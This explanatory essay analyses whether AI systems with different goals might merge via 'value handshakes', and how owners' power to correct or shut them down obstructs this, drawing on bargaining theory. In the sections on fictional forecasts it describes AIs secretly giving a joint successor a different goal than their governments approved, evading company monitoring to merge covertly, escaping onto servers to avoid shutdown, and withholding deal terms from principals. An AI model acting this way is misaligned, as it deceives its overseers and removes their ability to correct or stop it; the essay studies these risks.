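# Human principals and legal control as obstacles to mergers between AI systems

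## What would it mean for two AI systems to merge?

In an AI merger, two AI systems with different goals either hand their resources to a single system or both adopt a single goal. In both cases, the shared goal is a compromise between their original goals. The idea comes from a literature, much of it on blogs and mailing lists, about what AI systems might do if they became far more capable than people and still disagreed with each other about what the world should be used for. Competition between such systems would be wasteful, and open conflict more so, and several writers expect that they would foresee this and merge. Nobody has reported such a merger between real AI systems, so the case for it rests on argument and, in places, on fiction.

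An AI agent here means an AI system that acts and makes agreements to pursue a goal, usually on someone's behalf. A utility function is a rule that scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them. For example, an agent that cares only about paperclips has a utility function that rises with the number of paperclips and depends on nothing else.

### Trade or merger

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the basic argument in *trade or merge?*, a short message sent in July 2008 to SL4, a mailing list about the far future of technology. Dai (2008) started from two ordinary companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they have to bargain and enforce their contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each side knows things the other does not. Merging removes some of these problems but raises agency costs, which are the losses that arise when the people who run a business pursue their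 own ends. Managers build empires, employees shirk, and the company pays other employees to watch them.

Two AI systems would also have to choose between trading and merging, but the tradeoff would be different. Trading would still involve transaction costs on every deal. A merger, as Dai described it, means building a third AI that tries to maximize a weighted average of the two original utility functions, then transferring all information and physical assets to it. The new AI would have no goal besides the agreed one, so no one would need to police it for private ends. The original systems would only need to check once, while building it, that it will pursue that goal. Dai thought this much easier than finding out what program an existing AI is running, since that AI could display one program and run another.

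The two systems would exchange proposals for the new AI's design until they agreed on one, build it at a site both could monitor, transfer their resources to it in stages, and then shut down. Each would have to trust only what it could see being built, not the other's character.

Dai concluded that if merging is so much more efficient than trading, any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily into a "singleton", a single agent with no rivals. He also considered minds that cannot merge but can rewrite themselves. A group of these could all adopt one combined goal if someone, perhaps a trusted third party, enforced and verified the change. That process might stop at two blocs, because no third party would be left.

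### The value handshake

A decade later, the blogger Scott Alexander gave the idea its best-known illustration in *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), a half-joking essay on theology published on April Fools' Day. He imagined that humans build an AI that wants to turn the universe into paperclips, aliens in the Andromeda galaxy build one that wants thumbtacks, and the two eventually meet. War would expose each to total defeat and use up matter that could have become paperclips or thumbtacks. The winner might be too weak to resist a third party, and the loser might destroy everything out of spite or strategy. And if both systems can predict the odds beforehand, they have little reason to fight.

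Alexander thought that a paperclip AI and a thumbtack AI would do better to merge than to split the universe in half. Each side's goal would count in proportion to that side's strength. If the paperclip AI had a 60 percent chance of winning a war, both systems would rewrite themselves as one successor that pursues paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. This bargain is called a value handshake. Unlike a partition, it lets the successor use each resource for whatever it suits best, iron for one product and brass for the other, without trading across a border. The successor also presents a united front to outsiders.

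The merged goal is usually written as a weighted sum:

$$U = w_A \cdot U_A + w_B \cdot U_B$$

Here $U_A$ and $U_B$ are the utility functions of the two systems, and $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the weights they agree on. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would give one party more without giving the other less, and two sensible bargainers would not knowingly settle for anything worse. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, restate a result of the economist John Harsanyi that supports this form. When the parties share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to, an agent that acts for both of them behaves Pareto-optimally by maximizing a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. The result fails when their beliefs differ. *A fungibility theorem*, an essay that builds on work by Stuart Armstrong, applies the same form to a single agent with several values. Neither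 result determines the weights, which the parties settle by bargaining.

In an example with invented numbers, systems A and B each want as large a share of all resources as possible. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and the war would destroy a fifth of all resources, leaving the winner with 0.8 of the original total. A's expected share from fighting is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and B's is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. These add up to 0.80, so a merger would save 0.20, which the two systems would bargain over. If they split it equally, A gets 0.58 and B gets 0.42, each 0.10 more than its expected share from war.

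The equal division is an assumption. Any deal that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68 leaves neither side worse off than fighting, including the 0.60 and 0.40 split under Alexander's proportional rule. The two sides therefore still have much to bargain over even when both know the odds exactly. The calculation also assumes that A and B are indifferent to risk. A risk-averse system would accept a smaller certain share, and a rival that knew this could offer it less.

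Giving a goal a certain weight in the successor's utility function does not guarantee it the same share of resources. Suppose the successor maximizes 0.58 times A's resources plus 0.42 times B's. Moving one unit from B's goal to A's always raises the total by 0.16, so the successor would keep moving units until B's goal received nothing. The weights produce the intended shares only if each goal has diminishing returns. If each side's utility is the logarithm of its share, the best division gives each goal a share equal to its weight, 0.58 and 0.42. If the goals are instead all-or-nothing, with A and B each needing at least 60 percent of the universe and counting anything less as total failure, no division satisfies both, and the successor will always serve whichever has the larger weight.

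Two such systems could still avoid war by drawing lots, at odds of 58 to 42, over whose goal the successor gets. But if they draw before handing over their resources, A can lose the draw and fight anyway. If the draw used the same 60 to 40 odds as a war, this would raise A's total chance of winning from 0.6 to 0.84 (0.6 plus 0.6 of the remaining 0.4). B would foresee this and refuse to draw, so both have to give up the means to fight first. This is probably the clearest reason to prefer a merger to a treaty, because once the merger is complete, neither party is left to break the agreement.

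### Systems without a utility function

All of this assumes that each system has a utility function that someone could write down and multiply by a weight. Present AI systems have no explicit utility function. They are neural networks, very large collections of numbers that training has adjusted until the system behaves in a certain way, and no part of them lists the system's goals. Critics of the merger argument have said that talking about combining two such systems' utility functions makes little more sense than talking about combining two people's. They make a similar complaint about the idea that AI systems could inspect one another's code, which for a neural network is a bit like getting to know someone from a brain scan.

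Dai has answered that a merger does not need explicit utility functions. Two AI systems could negotiate and then build a joint successor, a new AI whose values are a compromise between theirs, however those values are stored. The nearest human equivalent would be having and raising children together, though Dai expects the AI version to take far fewer resources and be more reliable. He has also suggested that a system might isolate the part of its network that does the job of a utility function. If only some systems can do this, they would be able to merge and might outcompete the rest.

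The reply keeps the idea of a merger alive, but gives up much of the ease that made merging attractive in 2008. Dai's single check at construction is easy to picture for a program whose goal appears in its code. With a trained network, both parties could watch every step of the training and still be unsure what goals the resulting system has. Human developers have the same difficulty with their own systems. *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen's critique of a widely read forecast, suggests that advanced AI systems may have this fear about their direct successors, and may even hold back their work on a replacement unless they have strong guarantees that it will share their values. A system that worries about a successor it designs alone has more reason to worry when a rival helps with the design. Systems much better than people at AI research might solve this problem, so a joint successor could still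 be possible, but the argument for one depends on their having solved it.

### The missing owners

Companies have agency costs because their owners' interests can differ from those of the people who run the business for them. Dai draws a comparison with companies, but the two AI systems in Dai's message have no owners. In Alexander's essay, humans build the paperclip AI and then play no further part, and the superintelligences in the rest of the essay have complete control of their home universes.

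Real AI systems have principals, or owners. A principal is the person, firm or state that an AI system acts for and that can instruct, change or shut it down. Owners complicate the argument in two ways. First, the chips, data and money that a system would bring to a merger belong to its owner, so each AI would be transferring somebody else's property. Second, the 0.58 in the example measures success by A's goal. The owner shares in the gain if A wants what its owner wants, but if their goals differ, the merger may save A from a damaging war and leave the owner with nothing.

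In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai (2019) discussed a hope expressed by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson hoped that humans could live as comfortable retirees among far more capable machines, as long as the machines kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected human property. Dai objected that machines able to merge would not need laws to keep that peace. He also noted that an AI that humans can shut down or alter seemingly could not merge with one that humans cannot control in the same way. Hanson's hope and Dai's objection both concern a time when the machines no longer answer to anyone. Before then, whether a merger can happen depends on which of three cases applies: the principals approve the merger, their AI systems merge without their knowledge, or the systems have no principal.

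*AI 2027*, the fictional forecast that Gatlen criticizes, shows how principals can approve a merger without knowing its real terms. In one of its endings, the United States and China have each built up enormous arsenals with the help of their own superintelligent AI. As a way out, the two systems propose that both governments replace them with a joint successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for both nations to flourish. The governments agree, the two AIs design the successor together, and international monitors watch as America replaces the old system with the new one on all its chips. But the AIs have secretly given Consensus-1 a different goal, which is a compromise between their own. Despite the treaty, this merger belongs with those made behind the owners' backs, because neither government knew what it was approving.

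Gatlen finds cooperation between these two AIs implausible because one is much stronger and negotiation would be difficult. Unequal strength does not by itself rule out a value handshake, since the weaker side can accept a smaller weight in the joint successor's values, but it can shrink the gain from merging. If the stronger AI had a 99% chance of winning a war that would destroy only 1% of all resources, a merger would save only that 1%, and designing and checking a joint successor might easily use more than that.

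*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a second piece of fiction, from the AI Futures Project, includes all three cases. In it, a Chinese AI called Deep-1 receives a stolen copy of an American one, Agent-4. Deep-1 evades its own company's monitoring, talks to the copy, and combines with it into a single entity made of hundreds of thousands of instances of both. The scenario likens this to a "corporate merger", but the company that owns Deep-1 does not know about it. Agent-4 later escapes onto servers around the world and copies itself so widely that no government can switch off every copy.

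By the end, Deep-1's successor Deep-2 and the escaped Agent-4 have enough weapons to threaten a catastrophe, and they contact Elara-3, an AI loyal to the United States. The three agree to divide the universe beyond Earth. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 gets a quarter on behalf of its human allies. Deep-2 and Agent-4 would probably lose a war, but together they get well over what their strength alone would earn them, because Elara-3 cares about the deaths a war would cause and they do not. The three then design a common enforcer, also named Consensus-1. This is less than a full merger, because the original systems still exist, and even they are not entirely sure that they have built the deal into the enforcer's goals.

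The systems differ in what they tell their principals. Elara-3 reports the whole negotiation to the White House, which could refuse the deal but decides to go ahead. Deep-2 tells Beijing about the arms-control treaty that accompanies the deal but not about the division of space. Beijing might refuse the deal if it knew. Agent-4 gives the governments that host it the same partial account, but they could not call it back even if they learned the rest.

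## Why does an owner's power to correct or shut down an AI stand in the way?

An AI system is corrigible if it lets its principal correct it, change its goals or shut it down. Developers want this because training may give a system a goal that nobody intended, and they want to be able to fix the mistake once they notice it. Most goals give a system some reason to resist. For example, an AI whose goal is to make paperclips can't make any more after someone switches it off.

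An AI that its owner can correct or shut down seems to be a bad partner for a merger. Dai made this point in one sentence of *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* but left out the intermediate steps.

A merger needs a commitment that lasts. Each system gives up its resources and its separate goal at the start, and is then rewarded only for as long as the successor pursues the compromise. If someone removes B's goal from the successor after a week, B has given up everything for the thumbtacks made in that week.

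A corrigible AI cannot make such a commitment by itself, because its principal can change its goals and reclaim its resources. Dai extended the principal's control to the AI's successors and subagents. It is hard to see how corrigibility could work without this, since a system could avoid correction by building a replacement without an off switch and handing everything over to it. But the same control would also cover a joint successor. If A's owner keeps that control after the merger, the owner can rewrite a system that holds everything B used to have.

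If nobody controls B, as with Agent-4 after its escape, B's whole goal would depend on A's owner not rewriting the successor. If B has an owner too, either owner could rewrite the successor, and the first to do so would get all of it. Dai therefore doubted that a corrigible AI could merge with an uncontrolled one, or with one that is corrigible in a different way. He hedged the point with "seemingly" and said he was unsure whether anyone agreed. He linked to the post again in November 2025 in *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems in AI risk that he has tried to make clearer to others.

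Some researchers want safe AI to be about as competitive as unsafe AI, so that people who choose the safe version do not fall behind. Dai argued that the ability to coordinate with other AIs is probably an important part of being competitive, so a safety method that blocks merging creates a competitive disadvantage that is easy to overlook. In the example of A and B, a war leaves 0.80 of all resources and a merger leaves 1.00, so two uncontrolled systems that merge would end up with a quarter more than two equally strong corrigible systems that fight.

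That comparison favors Dai's argument, because corrigible systems that cannot merge might still trade or keep an uneasy peace, in which case they would lose much less. The disadvantage also matters only if corrigible systems compete with uncontrolled ones, because if every advanced AI is corrigible, they all share it.

### The commitment problem

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when war harms both sides. Both would be better off reaching the same outcome without fighting, and Fearon proved that under broad conditions there is a settlement that both prefer to war. He found two main reasons why rational leaders might still miss it. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff about it. The other is a commitment problem, in which both sides can see the better bargain,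 but at least one would have an incentive to break it later and no one can force that side to keep its word.

Fearon's commitment problem can arise without bluffing. In his examples, the states understand each other's motives perfectly, and those motives never change. The problem could therefore remain between two AI systems that can read each other's code. Much of the optimism about AI mergers concerns private information, because such systems cannot bluff and will agree on the odds of a war.

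His model of preventive war illustrates this. One state is growing stronger and cannot commit to not using its strength later. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the states are arguing over something that yields 1 unit a year, and that each year counts for 10 percent less than the year before, so that owning all of it forever is worth 10. The declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war today and a 0.3 chance from next year on, and a war would cost it 2 units. Fighting today is worth 0.6 × 10 − 2 = 4. If it waits, a later war will be worth only 0.3 × 10 − 2 = 1, so the rising state can then limit it to the equivalent, 0.1 a year. Even if the rising state gives up everything in the first year, waiting is worth only 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, less than fighting today.

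So the declining state attacks, even though a permanent half share, worth 5, would be better than war for both states. The rising state would promise it, but the declining state has no reason to believe the promise.

The power shift is larger in a merger, because the assets that change hands are themselves the source of power. Fearon discussed this case too, with strategic territory in place of chips and data. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. One of the main reasons was that the Finns feared he would use the advantage to press for more. The refusal led to a war that both sides wished to avoid.

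In a later model, *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon divided cooperation into two phases, in which states first bargain over which deal to adopt and then have to enforce it. A value handshake is appealing because it should remove the enforcement phase, as neither AI survives as a separate party that could break the deal. But the AIs' owners remain separate parties, and if an owner can revoke the deal, the enforcement problem returns.

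Better verification between the AIs would not remove this obstacle. B might inspect A thoroughly enough to know exactly what A wants and how it will behave. If A is corrigible, B learns that A will obey its owner's order to withdraw, but B cannot learn from A's code what the owner will want in two years.

The owners may already have urgent reasons to distrust each other. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's theory to states racing to build superintelligence and argues that commitment problems in particular create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one of them succeeds. If a merger required one such state to leave the other's resources alone indefinitely, that would be a demanding condition.

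### How much risk would a system accept?

The example of A and B gives a rough idea of how much revocation risk a merger can bear. A expects 0.48 from war and 0.58 from the merger, and B expects 0.32 and 0.42. Suppose that after the merger the other side's owner may revoke the deal, and that this would leave the injured party with a fallback of 0.10. If the chance of revocation is $q$, B's expected share from merging is

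$$(1 - q) \times 0.42 + q \times 0.10 = 0.42 - 0.32q$$

B prefers this to war only if it is more than 0.32, so $q$ has to be below 0.10/0.32, or about 31 percent. The same calculation for A gives 0.58 − 0.48$q$, which is more than 0.48 only if $q$ is below 0.10/0.48, or about 21 percent. In general the limit is

$$q^* = \frac{m - w}{m - f}$$

where $m$ is the party's share under the merger, $w$ its expected share from war and $f$ its fallback. Both systems gain the same 0.10 from merging, but A has more to lose, so the stronger system is the first to walk away. A better fallback makes both more tolerant:

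| Share left to the injured party | Highest chance of revocation B accepts | Highest chance A accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24% | 17% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 21% |
| 0.20 | 45% | 26% |
| 0.30 | 83% | 36% |

If the fallback is worth at least as much to a party as war (0.32 for B and 0.48 for A), that party loses nothing by trying the merger and will accept any risk of revocation short of certainty.

These limits assume that both systems are indifferent to risk, that revocation comes right after the merger, before either has benefited, and that each system takes into account only the risk from the other side's owner. They also assume that the gain is split equally. Giving A more to make up for its larger exposure helps only a little. If both owners are equally likely to revoke, the split that withstands the highest chance of revocation is about 0.61 for A and 0.39 for B, and the merger still fails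 once each owner's chance of revoking reaches 25 percent.

The least realistic assumption is probably that revocation happens at random. An owner chooses whether to revoke, and in this example it has a strong motive. If A's owner cares about resources and takes back everything except B's 0.10, its side ends up with 0.90 instead of 0.58. It would gain from revoking unless doing so destroyed more than 0.32 of all resources, or unless it feared retaliation or needed a reputation for keeping its word. B's owner has an even stronger motive, since its side would go from 0.42 to 0.90. If nothing restrains the owners, B should expect revocation with near certainty, and the deal falls far short of the 31 percent standard.

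### Ways around the problem

As Dai words it, his argument does not apply to two systems that are corrigible in the same way because they answer to the same authority. If the systems have always had the same owner, a merger only reorganizes that owner's property. Two rival owners would have to set up a joint body with sole power to correct the successor. Any change to the successor's goal might require both owners' keys, so that neither could rewrite it to take everything.

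The power to shut down the successor is harder to share. If either owner can do it alone, either can threaten to do so to get a larger share. If both must agree, an owner who sees the system going badly wrong has to persuade a rival before stopping it. Requiring agreement is still safer than having no off switch, but it gives up some of the protection corrigibility was meant to provide. The joint body would also need real control of the machines, which will be on some country's territory and under someone's guard. Even if rival owners were willing to create such a body, it would not help a corrigible AI merge with an ownerless one, unless the ownerless AI agreed to put itself under human control.

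An owner could also give up the power to revoke. Fearon noted that a rising state can have an incentive to transfer away some of its new strength, because doing so may save it from attack. He interpreted the old diplomatic practice of "compensation" as an example of this. States that gained territory were expected to let their rivals gain some too. A promise not to revoke would not be enough, because the law generally lets a principal withdraw an agent's authority even when doing so breaks a contract. The owner would have to become unable to revoke, or face a penalty large enough to deter it from revoking.

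Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, classifies the mechanisms that advanced AI systems might use to bind themselves and describes practical problems with each. *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* points to cryptographic commitment devices that already coordinate algorithmic agents with millions to billions of dollars at stake. It uses attacks on these devices to illustrate security problems that cooperative AI might face, and describes it as unclear whether current techniques would withstand real-world incentives. A cryptographic contract can put digital money beyond its former owner's reach, but not a data centre, because the owner can still cut the power.

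A penalty could be a bond, which the injured party collects if the other owner revokes. A's owner would have to post 0.32 to cover B's whole loss. That amount also removes the owner's motive to revoke, since 0.90 − 0.32 leaves 0.58, which is what its side would get by honouring the deal. B's owner would have to post 0.48. Together the bonds come to 0.80 of all resources, and a third party that neither owner can coerce would have to hold them. A third party that strong could probably enforce an ordinary treaty, so the two systems would have less need to merge.

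An owner who permanently gives up the power of revocation can no longer correct the successor if its goal turns out to be wrong, which is hard to rule out with a neural network. The owner therefore has to trade safety against the ability to make a binding commitment.

The last way around the problem is to transfer resources in stages, as Dai proposed in 2008. Suppose A and B each transfer a tenth of their resources at a time, and A's owner pulls out after B has sent its first instalment but before A has sent anything. B loses about a tenth of what it would have lost in a full merger, so its fallback is about 0.30 instead of 0.10, and it could accept a risk of around 83 percent. A footnote in Fearon's article supports the idea. He observed that war over strategic territory is possible only if the smallest feasible transfer causes a sudden large change in a state's chances of winning, so states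 that can trade land in small enough pieces can avoid war.

Merging AI systems can transfer money and computing time in small amounts, but not a trained model, because half of its weights are close to useless. A full copy is also impossible to take back. Partway through the transfer, one side may become strong enough to seize the rest.

While both sides still hold most of their resources, each can stop transferring them if the other does, but even a perfectly smooth transfer has to end. Fearon used two gunslingers to explain why this kind of conditional cooperation can fail. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, though both prefer peace to a gunfight. Neither can deter the other by threatening to retaliate later, because a dead man cannot retaliate. B is in a similar position after its last instalment. It has nothing left to withhold, and whether it gets its 0.42 depends on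 an owner who can still rewrite the successor.

Exchanging in steps works well for goods that each side keeps after receiving them. In a merger, however, B receives the successor's future behaviour, which it cannot keep in the same way. Each system could indefinitely hold enough in reserve to punish the other, but the two would then still be trading, with the transaction costs that the merger was meant to remove.

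### Growth under one owner

Later in 2019, Dai noticed that AI systems might get much of the benefit of merging without a value handshake. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, he considered what would happen if copies of one artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do roughly any mental work people do, were all corrigible to a single person.

Large companies have many advantages, such as spreading fixed costs over more sales. Two monopolies in different industries can also gain by combining. A steel monopoly that sells to a car monopoly charges more than its steel costs to make, so the carmaker buys less than would be best for the two together. If one company owns both, it can supply the steel at cost. But companies eventually stop growing, because the costs of coordinating people rise faster than the number of people. Dai attributed much of this to differences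 in values, which cause the agency costs he had described in 2008. Copies of one AI that all serve the chief executive would have almost none of these costs, so the company could keep growing. Considering only efficiency, he saw no reason why copies of one AGI should not run the entire economy.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, summarizing the post for a newsletter, found the argument compelling for human-level AI that does what its principal intends, but at first doubted that conflicting values were the main problem. In Shah's experience, large companies had trouble coordinating because the company's plan was too big and complicated for anyone to follow easily. Dai replied that a company with loyal workers could run its divisions almost as separate firms, with the centre stepping in only when coordination would help. Shah came to agree that conflicts of interest were the larger problem.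 Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Robin Hanson had said that even people with identical values can coordinate badly.

They disagreed more about whether anyone would allow such growth. Shah expected existing limits on corporate power to hold, and thought the greater danger was a government that no longer answered to its people. Dai thought that a country might put all its productive resources under one AGI, loyal to a leader or a small group, and outcompete countries that refused. Shah asked what countries are competing for when they are not at war, since a less efficient country does not vanish the way a bankrupt firm does. Dai answered that such a country would lose influence over the long-term future, and that the desire for power and prestige would push countries to compete much earlier.

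If Dai is right, corrigibility is less of a competitive handicap than his argument about merging suggests. The obedience that makes an AI an unreliable partner for a rival also lets one owner run a million copies of it without the usual losses. An owner could even buy a competitor and replace its AI with copies of its own, so the two systems would not have to negotiate over values. This works only where one owner can take control of the other side. If the United States and China each put their economies under a single AI, neither country could buy the other, and a merger between the two systems would still depend on two governments, either of which could undo it.

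## Could rival owners approve a merger of their AI systems?

Two owners might want to merge their AI systems even though each could undo the merger. Two governments, or two AI companies, could decide that a shared system is better than a race or a war and tell their AI systems to work out the terms. The AI systems would not need to hide the merger from their owners, and the owners could set up joint control of the successor before handing anything over. The owners would still have to find terms that both prefer to carrying on alone, and keep to them once events started to favor one side.

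### One machine for two owners

The fixed weighted sum of two utility functions suits parties who share beliefs, but rival owners often won't. They may disagree about how fast AI will improve or whether a new weapon works. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) worked out what a jointly owned machine should do for two parties who know they disagree about such things.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. The robot's sensors will show the cake with either a red or a green tint. Alice is 90 percent sure of red, and Bob is 90 percent sure of green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each of them gets 20. If it instead gives the whole cake to Alice when the tint is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Before the robot sees the tint, both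 therefore prefer the second policy.

No fixed pair of weights produces this policy. Whatever the tint, a robot gives Bob the whole cake if its weight on Alice's utility is below 1/3, cuts the cake in half if the weight is between 1/3 and 2/3, and gives Alice the whole cake if it is above 2/3. At exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these choices tie and the robot could let the tint decide between them, but then one of the owners can't expect more than 20. The owners have in effect bet on the tint, which doesn't affect how much either of them wants cake, and a robot with fixed weights can't give more weight to the winner's utility.

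Critch proved that a policy is Pareto-optimal exactly when, for some pair of starting weights, it follows two rules at every step. It uses each party's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that party. It also multiplies each party's weight by the probability that this party gave to everything the machine has observed so far. In symbols, at step $i$ the machine chooses the action $a$ that maximizes

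$$w_A \, P_A(o_{\le i} \mid do(a_{<i})) \, E_A[U_A \mid h_i, a] \; + \; w_B \, P_B(o_{\le i} \mid do(a_{<i})) \, E_B[U_B \mid h_i, a]$$

Here $o_{\le i}$ stands for the observations up to that point, $a_{<i}$ for the machine's earlier actions, and $h_i$ for the two together. $P_A$ is the probability that A's owner assigns to those observations given those actions, and $E_A$ is an expected value under the same owner's beliefs. The expected values depend on the machine's later actions, which it chooses by the same rule, so the calculation runs backwards from the final step. If both owners hold the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and drop out, which leaves Harsanyi's fixed sum.

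The weights themselves change in a simple way. If the owners gave probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$ to what has just happened, A's new weight is

$$w_A' = \frac{w_A \, p_A}{w_A \, p_A + w_B \, p_B}$$

Suppose the owners start with equal weights, and A's owner gives some event a probability of 0.8 while B's owner gives it 0.4. If the event happens, multiplying each owner's weight by the probability they gave it yields 0.40 and 0.20, so the weights become 2/3 for A's owner and 1/3 for B's. If it doesn't happen, the products are 0.10 and 0.30, and the weights become 1/4 and 3/4.

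Beforehand, A's owner expects to end up with a weight of 0.8 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/4, or about 0.58. B's owner, using its own probabilities, also expects about 0.58 for itself. Each signs believing it will probably have more than half the weight. This gives rivals a reason to approve a joint machine even if they have no war to avoid.

The result has limits that matter especially for rivals. Critch assumes that each party knows the other's beliefs and still disagrees. If Alice thinks Bob has seen something she hasn't, she should revise her own estimate before betting against him, and Critch suggests that she might give up some weight in exchange for his information. Two states with secret AI programs would constantly suspect each other of having such information. Pareto optimality also does not determine the starting weights, since even a machine that serves only one party is Pareto-optimal. An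 owner bargaining over the weights therefore has a motive to exaggerate how well it would do without a deal.

The most important disagreement may be over who would win a war, which the machine can never settle. In the earlier example, a war between A and B leaves the winner with 0.8 of all resources. If A's owner thinks A has a 0.8 chance of winning and B's owner thinks B has a 0.6 chance, they expect to get 0.64 and 0.48 of all resources from fighting, which adds up to 1.12, more than the total available. A merger prevents the war, so the machine never observes who would have won. To bet on their disagreement, the owners would have to bet on something related, such as the results of weapons tests.

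### When one owner loses the bet

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows Critch's rule and tested it in FrozenLake, a simple environment in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal. They gave it two principals. Principal 1 wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed that every move works as intended. Principal 2 wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed that the ice is slippery and that each move goes wrong with probability 0.2.

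On a grid with no slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2. Each successful move was slightly more likely under Principal 1's beliefs, so it multiplied the odds in that principal's favor by 1/0.8, or 1.25. Eight in a row multiply them by about 6. By the ninth frame, the evidence was strong enough that the agent turned towards goal 1. Under this rule, an overconfident owner can lose all influence after one unexpected event. On a slippery grid, the agent's first move failed, which Principal 1 had considered impossible, so that principal's weight dropped to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

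Desai and colleagues also looked at how the deal appears to the losing side while it is still running. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, using the loser's beliefs about the world, and averaged the reward. On the grid without slipping, Principal 2's expected reward held up until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They note that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

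Principal 2 would have a grievance, because the machine has dropped its goal after eight good moves in a row. By Principal 2's own beliefs, that run had a probability of about 0.17, which is bad luck but not very surprising. An owner with the power to revoke would be most tempted to use it at this point, when the machine is doing exactly what both owners agreed to. So the policy that looks best to both owners when they sign may be harder to maintain than a fixed split. The experiment can't show how often real owners would quit, because its principals were two sets of assumptions about a grid and neither could leave.

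Owners could limit how far the weights move. If they agree to keep both weights between 0.4 and 0.6 in the example with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, A's owner still expects an average weight of 0.56 for itself, and B's owner expects 0.52. The policy is no longer Pareto-optimal, but the owner whose weight falls keeps a large enough stake to have a reason to stay in the merger.

### Two approvals for one deal

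If AI systems negotiated a merger, their owners would probably keep the final decision. In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam described the same arrangement in international negotiation as a two-level game. At one level, the negotiators reach a tentative agreement with each other. At the other, each side decides at home whether to ratify it. Putnam called all the agreements that one side would ratify its win-set, and a deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

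In the example of A and B, both AI systems gain from any split that gives A between 0.48 and 0.68. If A's owner demands at least 0.55 and B's owner at least 0.45, only a split of 0.55 to 0.45 meets both demands. If B's owner demands 0.50 instead, the demands add up to 1.05 and no split can meet both, even though both AI systems would do better with a deal. An owner might well demand more than its AI would, because a merger can take away something that the AI doesn't value, such as the owner's power to change its mind later.

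A demanding owner can also be an advantage. Putnam drew on the economist Thomas Schelling's earlier observation that a negotiator constrained at home can often get more. If B's owner will accept anything above 0.32 while A's owner insists on 0.55, A's share can range from 0.55 to 0.68, and B can no longer push it down to 0.48. A corrigible AI can point to an owner who is able to refuse, which an ownerless AI can't do. But each owner has a motive to overstate its demands, and if both overstate them too much, no split will satisfy both.

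Putnam also separated voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a deal because it would rather not comply, from involuntary defection, in which a negotiator means to comply but can't get the deal ratified at home. Two AI systems that read each other's code perfectly could still face involuntary defection if their owners refused to ratify the merger. This would do the systems little harm as long as ratification came before any transfer of resources. But ratification doesn't prevent revocation, because an owner who approves a merger may regret it months later.

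An owner is also usually a group whose members may disagree. Putnam's main example was the 1978 Bonn economic summit, where West Germany and Japan agreed to stimulate their economies and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise to the world level. In his account, the deal was possible because a faction inside each government already wanted, for domestic reasons, what the other governments were asking for. A merger might likewise need officials or investors who want to end the race for their own reasons and can outvote those who expect to win it.

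To approve a successor's goals, the owners of two AI systems would have to rely largely on what the systems that designed it told them, whereas people who ratify a trade deal can read it themselves. The governments that approve the fictional treaty AI Consensus-1 rely on false information.

### What risk aversion adds

So far A and B have been indifferent to risk. Human owners are probably averse to it, which makes a deal easier. Suppose each owner values its share of all resources by the square root, so that going from nothing to a quarter is worth as much as going from a quarter to the whole. A 60 percent chance of 0.8 is then worth as much to A's owner as a guaranteed 0.29, and a 40 percent chance of 0.8 is worth as much to B's owner as a guaranteed 0.13. Both owners would therefore prefer a split to war if it gave A between 0.29 and 0.87. The range was previously 0.48 to 0.68.

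Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) takes this much further, with a hypothetical in which the United States and China both expect one of them to gain a decisive strategic advantage. This is a lead large enough to take nearly all future resources. The winner would control 10,000 units and the loser 1. Each power values every tenfold increase in its resources equally. If each has an even chance of winning, the gamble is worth as much to either as a guaranteed 100 units. An agreement to split the total in half would give each about 5,000.

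As one side pulls ahead, it demands more and there is less left to bargain over:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader accepts | Least the other side accepts | Left over to bargain about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

Some deal is possible unless one side is certain to win, and in this model both sides would accept an even split as long as neither has more than about a 92 percent chance of winning.

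Waiting reduces the expected gain from a deal. If the leader's chance is 80 percent today, a deal would save about 8,400 units. If news next year is equally likely to move that chance to 99 or 61 percent, a deal made after the news would save about 880 or 9,690 units, an average of roughly 5,280. Forethought concludes that the weaker side should want to settle early and that the leader has more reason to hold out, though the weaker side could win the leader's agreement by offering it a larger share.

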